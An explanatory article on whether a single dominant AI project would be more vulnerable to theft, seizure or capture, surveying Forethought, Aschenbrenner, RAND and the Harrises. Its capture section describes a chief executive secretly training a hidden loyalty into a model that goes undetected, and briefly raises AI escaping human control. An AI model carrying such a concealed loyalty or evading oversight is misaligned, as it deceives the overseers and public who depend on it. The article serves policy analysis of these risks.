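# A single dominant AI project as a target for theft, seizure and capture

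## What a single AI project would be, and what could be taken from it

A single AI project is the only organisation training frontier models (the most capable AI systems at a given time), at least within one bloc of countries. It could be a company, a state programme or an international body. The alternative is two or more independent organisations with roughly equal frontier models. Analysts disagree about which arrangement is safer, and much of the disagreement concerns security in a wide sense. If one project holds everything, anyone who breaks into it, seizes it by force or quietly takes control of it gets everything, but one site may be easier to guard than several.

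As of December 2026, no single AI project is dominant. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have models of nearly equal ability, and the best openly downloadable models, which come from Chinese developers, are some months behind. The heads of the leading companies decide for themselves when to release a model. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares this personal power to a president's sole authority over nuclear launch. The Super Intelligence Force that President Trump announced in October 2026 is a federal task force with no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). A single dominant project is therefore a proposal or a forecast, and it usually concerns AI more capable than today's. Such AI includes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or beat humans at every cognitive task, and superintelligence, which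 would far exceed human ability.

### Three forms it could take

A company could become the single project by getting far enough ahead of its rivals. In the usual account, a firm's models take over its AI research and produce better models, which speed up the research further, until a lead of some months becomes one that nobody can close. Cost might have the same effect, if training became so expensive that the market could support only one developer. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note that leans against centralising, responds to the cost argument. Suppose AGI brings in total revenue R and training costs each developer C. Two developers who split the market equally earn R/2 each, so both can stay in business as long as R is greater than 2C. Rising costs therefore favour fewer projects, but not necessarily only one. This calculation assumes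 that competition doesn't reduce total revenue, though price wars usually do. Antitrust law is a further obstacle to monopoly.

A government could also create a single project by merging its country's existing AI companies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, gave the best-known version in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expected the leading American developers to merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) into a joint venture with the big cloud companies and the state. His model was the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, which would not require formal nationalisation. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure location, and Congress would pay for the chips and power. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, treat a US national project as one of four possible futures and think it unacceptably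 dangerous. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to frontier development. They rate the risk of misuse by outsiders as low in this scenario, because dangerous capabilities would spread less, but they rate the risks of war, loss of control over the AI, and a lasting bad regime as high.

The remaining possibility is an international consortium. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) sketches a coalition of democracies with fixed, weighted votes. The members would start with an interim agreement and have to renegotiate it after some years, as the members of the satellite consortium Intelsat once did. If one member government turned authoritarian, the others could resist it. A consortium might also include every country important to making advanced chips, which would leave fewer outsiders able to threaten it.

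Who poses a danger depends on whether a company, a government or a consortium runs the project. A company is subject to a government with far more hard power, and Forethought expects that government to intervene, by force or threat, once the company looks too strong. A national project has no such overseer at home, and the people best placed to misuse it already control it. A consortium divides control among its members, but its data centres still have to be located in some country, which could seize them.

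### Where the proposal comes from

The earliest precursor of the idea is the "singleton". Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, used the term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. He had introduced the concept informally in 2002. It is much broader than an AI project and would include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or even a moral code that everybody enforced on everybody else. But Bostrom named a decisive lead in AI as one plausible way for a singleton to form, and he presented both sides of a debate that has changed little since. A singleton could end arms races and solve other problems that rival powers cannot solve between them. But with a singleton, he wrote, "all the eggs are in one basket." A badly run state gets overtaken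 or invaded, or its people leave or see something better across the border, whereas a bad singleton faces none of these corrections.

The idea reached Washington in 2024. Aschenbrenner published his manuscript on 4 June, according to *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024), a critical review of it. In November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a version of the idea the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all twelve commissioners approved. It asked Congress to fund "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, a reference to the secret wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. The two specific measures were milder than the name suggests. The Commission recommended that Congress authorise the executive branch to sign broad multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies,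 and that the defence secretary give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which moves an order to the front of a manufacturer's queue. Neither measure would merge companies, and the Commission wrote of leading companies in the plural.

Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, according to an article by Gibbons, which argues that nuclear analogies mislead AI policy. Aschenbrenner went further and predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, perhaps starting as early as late 2026. He insisted that this was a forecast, not a wish. That period has only just begun, and the AI companies are still separate. Forethought doubts that they will ever have to merge. A government that cares about AI for national security reasons can get deeply involved through defence contracts and public-private partnerships while several developers remain.

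### What there is to take

A frontier model is physically a very large file. Developers choose an architecture, the fixed plan of how the model's calculations connect. A training program then repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers within that plan until the model predicts its training data well and performs the tasks the developers set. The finished numbers are the model weights, and they contain nearly everything the training money bought. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the US research organisation RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that cost but still needs the architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and chips to run the model on. RAND put the running cost in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models process),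 or about 750 words. The defender's one natural advantage is the file's size. It takes up terabytes, so an unusual transfer is easier to notice and stop.

A competitor can also use distillation, which means training a second model on the outputs of the first. This reproduces part of the first model's ability without access to its weights.

Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods by which a developer trains better models with the same computing power. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the RAND study of weights, indicates how much such methods are worth. The computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is a factor of 2^(12/8), or roughly 2.8, per year. Whoever learns the methods can get more out of every chip they own, both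 now and when training later models. For example, a rival might have obtained reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that made chatbots usable, before researchers published it. It would not have had a new model to run that day, but it could have improved every language model it trained from then on.

These secrets are much harder to protect than weights because they sit in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some of the best are brief enough to pass on in conversation. Experts at a RAND workshop thought that the core idea of the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. But a secret is of little use to someone without the chips, data and engineers to apply it. Many also lose their value over time, some within weeks, as others discover the same technique.

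Compute is the chips, data centres and power that developers use to train and run models. It cannot be copied, so anyone who wants a project's compute has to occupy it, requisition it or gain control of the people who operate it. The project's staff cannot be copied either, but an outsider can hire, bribe or blackmail them, or plant someone among them. Anyone who takes over the project and drives the staff away will have machines that few other people know how to use.

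The last item, the authority to instruct the systems already at work, is the least tangible and may matter most. Somebody has to write the document that sets out how a project's AI behaves and whom it obeys, and rule on the cases the document leaves unclear. Forethought expects this to be the project's governing board by default, which would give the board control over the present systems and any they go on to build. Once AI systems run laboratories, companies or weapons, a person who holds that authority can control them without stealing any files.

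### Theft, seizure and capture

Theft here means copying weights or secrets without permission. In March 2023 Meta's language model LLaMA leaked onto the internet. Meta could not retrieve the copies, but it kept working with its own.

Seizure means taking command of a project from outside, by law, threat or force. For example, a government alarmed by a company's newest AI model might take control of the model by sending officials to the data centres, dismissing the directors and changing the passwords.

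Capture means gaining control from within, or by political influence, while the project's outward form stays the same. For example, a chief executive could have two trusted engineers train a secret loyalty into the next model, a hidden disposition to serve the chief executive's interests over everyone else's. The board would still meet, inspectors would still come, and customers would still get polite and useful answers. Perhaps nobody would discover the loyalty until the model was in use across the government.

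Theft spreads power, dangerously or not, because it adds a second holder of the capability. Seizure and capture leave power as concentrated as before but in different hands. Everyone knows who holds the capability after a seizure, but after a capture people are mistaken about who does. Encryption and guards give considerable protection against thieves. They give much less against a lawful order, because the staff who hold the keys will probably hand them over, and less still against a captor, who already has the keys.

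A project's attack surface consists of the people, machines, buildings and suppliers through which someone could compromise it. For the theft of weights alone, RAND catalogued 38 methods in nine categories, including password cracking, doctored software from suppliers, bribery and military takeover. It grades protection on five security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop the top operations of the most capable states. Because the levels are based on how strong an attacker a defence can resist, they are a poor guide to the threat from attackers who control the defence.

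### Who might take it

The possible takers want different things, and so they would go about it differently.

| Taker | What it would want most | Likely means |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intelligence service | Weights, for the capability at once; algorithmic secrets, to build the next model at home | Theft |
| Home government | Command of compute, staff and releases | Seizure by law or threat |
| Armed forces | Military use of the systems; the data centres | Seizure, with or without civilian orders |
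| Political faction | Authority to instruct the systems, before opponents notice | Capture |
| The project's own leaders | The same authority, free of board, owners and state | Capture |
| Criminals | A model without safeguards, or something to sell | Theft |

The table lists only the most likely means. A foreign state might also use threats instead of theft. Forethought imagines other countries threatening war, or withholding parts that chip factories need, until the leading country shares its weights. If they feared a rival's dominance enough, they might instead bomb the project, which would deny it to its owner without taking anything.

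A project's own government can steal from it as well as seize it. Most of RAND's analysis of state attackers assumes that a foreign intelligence service is secretly copying model weights, but RAND also warns that protecting them will be significantly harder for developers in countries whose own intelligence services have a history of operating domestically.

Forethought thinks the project's chief executive could outwit the board, collude with it or, once AGI exists, ignore it. Aschenbrenner worries about the project's leaders too, and about their juniors. He thought security inside the AI companies was so loose that an unvetted employee could go rogue unnoticed. He concludes that the state must take charge, but then officials and officers would replace the chief executive as the likely captors.

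Criminals can make the least direct use of what they steal, since few gangs own the chips to run a frontier model at scale or to use a new training method. But they can sell what they cannot use, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out about stolen methods. The prize is what an attacker gains from success, as that attacker values it, so the same file can be a far larger prize for a state with idle data centres than for a gang.

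## The case that one project is one prize

If the United States merged its leading AI companies, the merged project could afford better security and would have fewer networks to protect. But foreign spies who now divide their time among several companies would have a single, more valuable target. Critics of centralisation think this could cancel out the gains in security. Some of them add that the worst dangers come from people who command the security staff.

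### The argument in five premises

Different writers defend different parts of the argument. The whole of it runs as follows:

1. Merging projects raises the value of the best target.
2. Attackers spend in proportion to what a target is worth to them.
3. Defence does not keep pace with the attackers' extra spending.
4. One successful attack yields all frontier capability.
5. Nobody outside the project has the means to resist whoever controls it.

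A merger would raise the value of the best target. The merged project would pool its members' chips, staff and unpublished methods, so its best model would probably be better than any member could have trained alone by the same date. There would also be fewer substitutes. Today someone who fails to steal a model from Anthropic can rent a nearly equal one from OpenAI or Google. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson point out in Forethought's 2024 note on centralisation that competition pushes companies to sell their best systems early. Without that pressure, a single project could keep its strongest models to itself, and outsiders could then get them only by theft.

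The premise about attackers' spending requires only that effort rises with value, not that it rises in proportion. But a model of a given ability is equally useful to a thief whoever trained it, so it isn't obvious why a merger would attract more effort. The most likely reason is that rivals would read the merger as a signal. A government that puts everything into one AI project shows that it expects AGI to decide the balance of power, and a foreign state that had treated AI companies as one intelligence target among many might then make them its top priority. A merger for safety would send a weaker signal than a merger to beat China. Forethought adds that the attacks might be earlier as well as stronger, which would leave the project less time to put its defences in place.

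A single project would have more to spend on defence, but that money may not buy protection quickly. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (Peterson, Miller and Duettmann), an older paper in favour of decentralised approaches, argues that engineers have known most of the techniques for building secure computers since the 1960s and 1970s. But a multi-trillion-dollar body of software rests on insecure foundations, and replacing it would mean rebuilding nearly everything. The paper predicts that after a major breach, institutions will put even more money into the methods that have just failed, because those count as best practice. It also notes that attacks get easier with time. For example, once experts understood Stuxnet, one of the most sophisticated pieces of malware of its day, much less skilled attackers could reuse it.

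This is a good reason to doubt security budgets, but it applies to several projects as much as to one, because they would all run on the same bad foundations. Critics have to rely on earlier attacks, or on size, to show that a single project would fall behind. Suppose three companies with 2,000 employees each merge, and the government then doubles the staff. A foreign recruiter would have 12,000 people to approach instead of 6,000. Forethought accepts that a project much larger than the companies it replaced could be easier to get into.

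The premise that one success yields everything follows from a merger putting rival companies' secrets in one place. A spy inside OpenAI today learns OpenAI's methods but not Google's. After a merger, the same spy could reach both, along with the only frontier model weights.

A rival developer can aid resistance because its systems are good enough to examine a competitor's models, defend networks against them, and help a court or legislature find out what is going on. Without rivals, only the project itself has such systems. Supporters of a national project accept much of this. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says that superintelligence would concentrate power in unprecedented ways and that the traditional checks and balances "weren't designed for this." It proposes controls like the nuclear chain of command, so that no one person or group could use the technology unchecked.

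### What each threat requires

| Premise | Theft | Seizure | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging raises the value of the best target | Essential | Adds to the motive | Adds to the motive |
| Attackers spend in proportion to value | Essential | Minor, since a legal order costs little | Minor, since insiders already have access |
| Defence does not keep pace | Essential | Unnecessary if the guards obey the order | Unnecessary if the captor commands the guards |
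| One success yields all frontier capability | Essential | True of any single project | True of any single project |
| Nobody outside can resist | Unnecessary, since the victim keeps its models | Carries most of the weight | Carries most of the weight |

The argument from theft depends on several claims and fails if any of them is false. For example, it fails if defence keeps pace with attack, because a bigger prize would then also be better guarded. The argument from seizure and capture depends on far fewer claims. It would hold even if the project were perfectly protected against foreign spies, because it concerns what happens when someone already controls the project and no one else has anything comparable.

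One objection is that a world with several projects would also contain valuable targets, so pointing out that a single project would be tempting proves very little. Critics of a single project have to show that it would be worse than several.

It is surprisingly hard to show that merging AI projects makes theft more likely. If three companies have nearly equal models, a thief needs only one of them and can pick the company with the worst security. Suppose each company has a 10 per cent chance of losing its weights each year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. Merging them makes a theft more likely only if extra attention from attackers pushes the single project's risk above 27 per cent, nearly three times what each company faced before, despite its better security. The threshold is lower if the same flaw or supplier would expose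 all three companies at once, and it falls to 10 per cent if either all three would lose their weights or none would. Even if theft is no more likely, it might do more harm, because the single project's model would be further ahead of anything else in the world.

Capture, by contrast, becomes less likely with more projects, because anyone who wanted control of all frontier capability would have to capture all three companies. If each attempt independently has a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is 0.1³, or one in a thousand, compared with one in ten for a single project. Independence is a reasonable assumption for a scheming chief executive, who has no authority over the other companies, but a poor one for a government, which can send the same order to three companies almost as easily as to one. Several projects therefore protect strongly against capture by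 a company's own leaders but much less against seizure by the state.

How much a merger changes also depends on the starting point. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, warns of a drift towards letting a few private companies decide who can work at the frontier. He takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously and proposes a well-funded research commons, not openness at any cost. Going from three developers to one is a smaller change than going from thirty to one, but it still removes the last independent rival.

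### Fear of theft

The worry about theft is older than the proposals for a national project. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) argues against licences for powerful models, but its reasoning applies to any policy that leaves the best models in few hands. It argues that people who cannot get access legally will train their own models or obtain existing ones by bribery, blackmail or theft. It warns of a society in which the only groups with the most powerful models are those rich enough to train them or unscrupulous enough to steal them. The argument is weaker while anyone can download a model only some months behind the best. It would become stronger again if a single project stopped selling its top models and the free ones fell further behind.

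Goertzel, in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, attacks secrecy more directly. He admits he has a stake in the outcome, because he has spent decades on his own approach to AGI and wants it to run on a network of ordinary computers that nobody owns. He argues that a closed laboratory's lead comes from secrecy and "decays under espionage", and that the underlying capability will reach everyone within months whoever is ahead. He wants a network from which nobody can extract the dangerous abilities, rather than plain openness, because anyone can download an open model, train away its safeguards and run it alone.

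Goertzel, in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, describes how this might work. His system, Hyperon, reasons partly in explicit logical steps, and the hard part is choosing which step to take next. It learns to choose from experience in many fields, such as biology and finance, and Goertzel expects the combined lessons to be far more powerful than those from any one field. The combined chooser is therefore the thing a thief would want, and the network would never store it in one place. Secret sharing, a cryptographic technique, would split it into fragments on many machines. The machines would then work out each next step together through secure multiparty computation, which produces an answer without letting any participant see the whole. Suppose Cap(W) is the ability of the live network W, Fork(W) is the most that an attacker with a given budget and time could extract from it, and θ is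 the level at which a detached copy could cause a catastrophe. The aim is

Fork(W) < θ < Cap(W).

Goertzel lists many ways this could fail. An attacker could study the network's answers and train an imitation, or corrupt enough of the machines' operators. One careless log file could expose the whole policy. A young network would not yet have the protection, and a determined state might rebuild the capability elsewhere. The design also does not stop authorised users from asking for something terrible. In a network where votes depend on financial stakes, large holders might buy control, which would be another form of capture.

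The design is also unproven on frontier models, where it matters most, because developers build those in enormous data centres and not on scattered home computers. But it helps explain why one success yields everything with current models, which developers store as files that a thief can copy and run. A different design, perhaps even inside a single project, could make that less true.

### Fear of seizure and capture

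In *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) compares a single successful AGI project to the ring in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which can give its owner power over the whole world and corrupts the people who use it. He hardly discusses theft. The essay is deliberately one-sided. He accepts that centralisation may be inevitable, or even the best option available, but wants whoever chooses it to be fully aware of the drawbacks.

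Whatever its intentions, a project strong enough to take over the world deprives every other country, organisation and person of their say. Even if it treats them well, they live at its mercy. He thinks there is something illegitimate in that, much as there is something wrong with owning a slave, however kindly the owner treats them.

Cotton-Barratt argues that people and organisations behave well partly because others reward them for it and punish them when they don't. Over time this pressure changes what they want, because faking good motives is often harder than having them. Someone with enough power no longer feels the pressure. Their subordinates hide bad news from them, and people who reach such positions are more likely than most to have done something unethical to get there. He also argues that an organisation that has great power, or is merely expected to gain it, "may attract power-seeking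 individuals who try to control it." On this account, the struggle for control could start long before the project has built anything worth stealing.

He thinks three projects would be a good deal safer than one. They would compete to sell their services, which would give everyone else strong AI and some bargaining power. Customers could, for instance, demand evidence that the systems were not secretly loyal to their developers. If one project behaved badly, the other two could punish it. The projects could also collude, which would be nearly the same as having only one. This argument draws on how power works in general and has no evidence specific to AI, but the mechanisms are familiar.

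Automation may weaken another check. A company that depends on its engineers needs their cooperation, and so does anyone who takes the company over. According to *The main impact from automated AI production concentration*, the more a firm has automated, the easier it may be to seize, openly or subtly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described AGI as a "country of geniuses in a data center". *All Watched Over* (2026) raises the question of who would rule that country. The candidates include the company that owns the data centre and the AI itself.

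In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes both outright nationalisation and "soft" forms of government control such as equity stakes. Both had supporters in Washington by then. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the government to own half of the large AI companies, and Trump administration officials had reportedly talked to OpenAI and Anthropic about shares in their firms or their profits. Thierer predicts that government control would lead to less innovation and a weaker position against foreign competitors. He also predicts cronyism and control of speech, the two risks that concern capture.

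Thierer cites Alfred Kahn on cronyism. Kahn was the economist whom President Carter brought in to deal with the board that set American airline routes and fares. He found the board so devoted to protecting existing airlines that he saw abolishing it as the only effective remedy. Thierer's example of control is the steel industry, where the Trump administration used its special stake in the partnership between Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. An official with similar leverage over an AI company could pressure it over what its models tell people. When the administration moved to take 5 per cent of OpenAI, Thierer warned in the R Street Institute's *Statement on the Trump administration's proposed stake in OpenAI* that companies would spend their time currying favour with the government. *Misalignment by design*, from the free-market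 Competitive Enterprise Institute, extends the worry to data centres and electricity, which could become choke points for everything that depends on them.

Thierer never mentions theft, and his argument isn't strictly about having one project, since a government with a special share in each of three companies could influence all three. But having only one project makes the problem he describes worse, because people who distrust a model whose developer is under political pressure can't switch to another. And if the state creates the single project by force, that is already a seizure. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers that scenario and suggests that the US government might be able to do this with the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry.

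### Forethought's verdict

Forethought's note is the most careful attempt to weigh theft and capture together. Hadshar and Davidson compare a world with several western developers, in practice American ones, to one in which the government has merged them or closed all but the leader. They still count several companies under strict common rules as several projects, because their test is whether only one organisation does pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of building a model.

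They think the weights of a single project would be harder to steal but that the motive to steal them would be stronger, and they cannot tell which effect would be larger. They point out that better security keeps out the weakest attackers first, whereas China is among the most capable and would have the most reason to try harder. Centralising would therefore probably do more to keep dangerous models from criminals and minor states than from China, the attacker that advocates of the merger talk about most.

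They are also unsure how a single project would affect the race with China. Pooling American chips might lengthen the American lead and leave more time for caution. But China might centralise in response, or try to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan. And politicians who had created a single project to win a race would find it awkward to pause to check for danger.

Forethought's main worry is that a merger would concentrate power. It would remove the competitors best able to expose wrongdoing, including secret loyalties, and leave the rest of the world with worse access to advanced AI. It would also bind the project more tightly to the government, because a president who now has to divide attention among five companies could give all of it to one. Forethought concedes that fierce competition might give a chief executive an excuse to skip the checks that would catch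 a secret loyalty.

They conclude, with great uncertainty, that centralising is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power, not because of the risk of theft. They say they would change their minds if only a single project could reach adequate security, if regulation failed to restrain competing companies, or if China did not speed up after all. On security, they see no reason in principle why the government couldn't protect several projects, but they disclaim expertise. Their view also depends on their estimate that the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals is below 10 per cent. Someone who thinks it much higher could reasonably accept more concentration of power to reduce it.

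A critic pressed that last point in the discussion beneath Forethought's note, comparing each new AGI to a ball drawn from an urn that contains some disastrous ones. If one bad ball can ruin everything, the critic argued, the world should make as few draws as possible, and more projects mean more draws. A respondent countered that one good ball might save everyone, since a single careful developer could find a way to make AI safe and show the others how. But the respondent conceded that the balance could shift toward fewer projects once AI can design weapons capable of ending the world. The added risk of a disastrous draw is a real cost of having several projects, and the prize argument does not rebut it.

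Hadshar and Davidson think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement is larger than the difference between having one project and having several. They would rather improve both arrangements than campaign for one. They still lean against a single project because they have seen no convincing plan to stop it from ignoring its checks and balances once it is powerful enough to do so.

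## The case that one project can be defended better

Some writers think that only a single project could be secure enough, and being persuaded of this is one of the things that would change Forethought's mind. These writers argue that no private company can stop a determined intelligence service from stealing its models, that a government can protect very few sites well enough, and that a country with several near-equal developers is only as safe as the most careless one.

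### Fewer things to guard

Three companies have three sets of networks, offices and suppliers, and an attacker can use any of them. A merged project could drop the duplicates. One critic, commenting on Forethought's note, gave the example that security staff would have to check one collection of software libraries instead of three slightly different ones. The critic also rejected Forethought's worry that a merged project might outgrow the companies it replaced, because a fair comparison would hold total resources fixed. That is a reasonable method, but a government that merges its AI companies to win a race is unlikely to hold their resources fixed.

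The best defences are also expensive to set up. *America's Superintelligence Project*, by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the firm Gladstone AI, draws on a year of interviews with more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators who inspected a working data centre. One of them thought that an attack costing about $20,000 could destroy a key component of the $2 billion facility, and the site's head of security said repairs would take at least six months. Fixing that weakness would cost a few hundred thousand dollars, but others are harder to fix. Spies can read what a computer is doing from its electromagnetic emissions, and keeping the servers far enough from the walls to prevent this would mean redesigning the whole campus. One Taiwanese company makes about 70 per cent of the small controller chips that supervise servers even when the servers are switched off, and the Harrises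 want an American replacement.

Several teams were studying whether engineers could upgrade an existing data centre to this standard, and their preliminary answer was no. The Harrises therefore want a new site, far from cities, with security designed in from the start. Building one such site costs less than building five. The saving is smaller for a component such as the controller chip, because every company can buy a safe one once somebody has designed it.

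Their own reasoning also shows a danger in relying on one site. If saboteurs wrecked the secure data centre in the middle of a race, the project would have to stop or move its work somewhere less secure, where the weights would be easier to steal. The obvious precaution is a second secure site, but that would lose some of the saving from having only one. Intelligence specialists told the Harrises that spreading one training cluster across several campuses would make the links between them too vulnerable.

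### Protection that only a state can supply

Aschenbrenner argued for state protection in "Lock Down the Labs", the security chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He accepted that companies could do far better on their own. Some trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation, and he thought only dozens of people at each AI company needed to know the details of any one breakthrough. Carefully vetting and monitoring those people might defeat ordinary industrial espionage.

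He did not think it would defeat an intelligence service with billions of dollars and thousands of staff that had made AI its first priority. A security expert had estimated that China would probably still get the weights after a private crash programme, and that only something like a government project could bring that probability below 10 per cent. This is one unnamed person's judgement, but it is the closest the chapter comes to measuring what a government project would add.

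The government's advantage comes partly from its legal powers and partly from its experience. It can investigate employees' private lives, threaten leakers with prison and guard a data centre like a military base. The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic espionage, could attack the project's systems to find their weaknesses. Researchers would work in rooms built to prevent eavesdropping, on networks with no outside connection, and nobody could run code without other people's approval. Aschenbrenner wanted the same protection for the data centres that run finished models, because those data centres also hold copies of the weights.

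The Harrises also call for offensive counter-intelligence, which a private company can't lawfully conduct. The intelligence and special forces veterans they interviewed insisted that guards and encryption would never be enough, and that the project would need officers to hunt for spies and disrupt the foreign services behind them.

None of this requires a single project unless state protection is scarce, and there is some evidence that it is. The Harrises found the normal process for granting top-secret clearances too slow even for one project. They propose private background checks instead, though these could also serve several companies. One of the researchers behind Forethought's note told critics that the US government could probably protect two to five projects at SL4, the second-highest level on RAND's scale, and perhaps at SL5. The disagreement is about how many vetting officers, counterintelligence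 staff and secure sites the government could spare, which outsiders can only guess.

Aschenbrenner has another argument for state involvement. A security measure that slows research by 10 per cent may ruin a company that adopts it alone, though the country would be better off if every company adopted it. The Harrises report a former OpenAI researcher's guess that the company's leaders expected only a light penalty for bad security but feared losing the race if they improved it. The usual remedy is a rule that binds all competitors equally, so the argument supports compulsory security standards at least as well as it supports a merger.

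### Aschenbrenner's forecast of leaks

Aschenbrenner predicted that American companies would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to China within 12 to 24 months, or by June 2026 at the latest. He meant methods rather than model weights, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and training on data that models write themselves. He expected these methods to carry AI past the limits of human-written text. He thought that keeping them secret would leave Chinese developers stuck and could give American companies an advantage equivalent to 10 to 100 times more computing power.

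The deadline has passed, but the forecast is hard to score because someone who steals a method has no reason to announce it. Ten months after Aschenbrenner wrote, the Harrises reported that the Chinese Communist Party had almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory in the United States. They advised the government to assume that China already knew all the companies' algorithmic secrets. They relied on public reports of espionage and on mostly unnamed insiders and former officials. One former OpenAI researcher described two flaws that together would have let someone steal the company's most valuable weights unnoticed, and said that both had gone unrepaired for months. Such insiders may well know more than they can publish, but the existence of the flaws does not show that a spy used them.

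Chinese developers did obtain much of what Aschenbrenner wanted to keep from them. In January 2025, seven months after his forecast, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that learned to reason largely through reinforcement learning. R1 matched o1, the best model OpenAI then offered to the public, on many important tests. The Harrises themselves treat R1 and its predecessor V3 as evidence of independent Chinese progress. They credit V3 with three simple techniques that together made training more than ten times as efficient, and DeepSeek published all three.

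So the breakthroughs reached China in time, but Chinese researchers may have made many of them independently. If they did, locking down the American laboratories would have gained less time than Aschenbrenner hoped, whether the United States had one project or several. His argument for protecting weights is less affected, since a rival cannot reinvent a particular file.

### The weakest link

Another of Forethought's critics did not believe that several projects could ever be nearly as secure as one. A thief can pick the worst-guarded of several near-equal companies, so the others' spending to protect their weights does little for the country. More projects also mean more people who know how to build such a model and might leak what they know or turn out to be spies.

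This argument depends on the companies having similar capabilities. If the careless one is a year behind, a thief who robs it gets a model a year behind the leader's. The argument also works better for weights than for methods, because each company has secrets that the others lack. But the leading American companies are close in capability now, so the argument is currently quite strong.

The Forethought researcher agreed that a single project would probably be more secure, but thought the critic should have asked whether the worst-guarded company is secure enough, not whether it is as secure as a merged project would be. If the government could secure all three companies well enough to keep China out, merging them would add little. If it could not secure even a merged project that well, a merger might still stop weaker thieves but would not stop China. The argument for merging is strongest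 if the government can protect one project well enough but not three.

### One body to inspect

Chinese agencies spy freely on American companies and American agencies do not, so the Harrises conclude that Beijing may at times know more about OpenAI's latest work than Washington does. Researchers told them that some companies' policy teams filter what officials hear, and that managers try to crack down on staff they suspect of talking to the government. In a national project, overseers would speak to the researchers directly and constantly.

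*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, which takes no position on whether to centralise, describes how inspection could work. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever they scaled up training by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a dangerous ability from a set list. The reports would go to the project's leaders, its internal auditors and a separate team that estimates the risk of catastrophe. Congress would give an expert board the legal power to block the training of a new model. Urgent warnings would travel through something like CRITIC, a messaging system that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

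Congress could impose almost all of this on several companies. A single project has the further advantage that one order can stop everything. This matters to people who fear that AI will escape human control. Barnett and Scher accept that a halt would be simpler with fewer developers to coordinate. They add that a national project that recognised the danger could start building the technology needed to enforce a worldwide halt.

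They still oppose such a project. They rate lightly regulated private companies as bringing more risk of misuse, less risk of war and of a lasting bad regime, and the same high risk of losing control of the AI. A single project is easier to halt only if the people in charge are willing to halt it.

### Whether the companies are already top targets

Critics say a merger would create a more tempting target. The Harrises reply that China already spies on all the leading laboratories, and that it isn't clear China could pursue superintelligence much harder than it does now. They consider sabotage just as likely if private companies carry on alone. If attackers are already doing all they can, a more tempting target would not make them try harder, and the merger's effect on security would depend only on how much it improved defence.

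Aschenbrenner's view implies a different reply, that a merger could affect only how soon foreign states began their full effort. In 2024 he thought China had not yet grasped the importance of AGI and was holding back its most extreme methods. But he expected AI to become every intelligence agency's top priority within a few years, whoever ran the laboratories. This reply seems more plausible than the Harrises' claim, because hacking and recruiting spies are much less extreme than the special forces raids he thought might follow.

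A merger might also make those raids happen sooner, which partly supports the critics. The Harrises expect a national project to use too much electricity to hide, and they predict that China would respond by speeding up its own work and trying to disrupt the American project. Barnett and Scher think private development has the advantage of alarming China less.

Some of Forethought's critics replied that earlier attacks would capture weaker models, which would do less harm. They wanted to compare one project with several when their models were equally capable, rather than on the same date. The Forethought researcher accepted that weaker models might matter less, but was not confident that strong defences would be ready before the models became dangerous. The claim that a merger adds little temptation is therefore more convincing in the long run than just after the merger, when the new defences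 are unfinished.

### Who would command the project

Aschenbrenner sees government control as protection against capture. In *Situational Awareness* he warns that the head of a private company with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the US government. He prefers to rely on courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders, because these have restrained the state for centuries, whereas the special governance arrangements of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested." This probably refers to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and had to take him back within days. He also points out that the American armed forces could already seize power if they wanted to, and that nobody tries to prevent this by giving private companies nuclear weapons.

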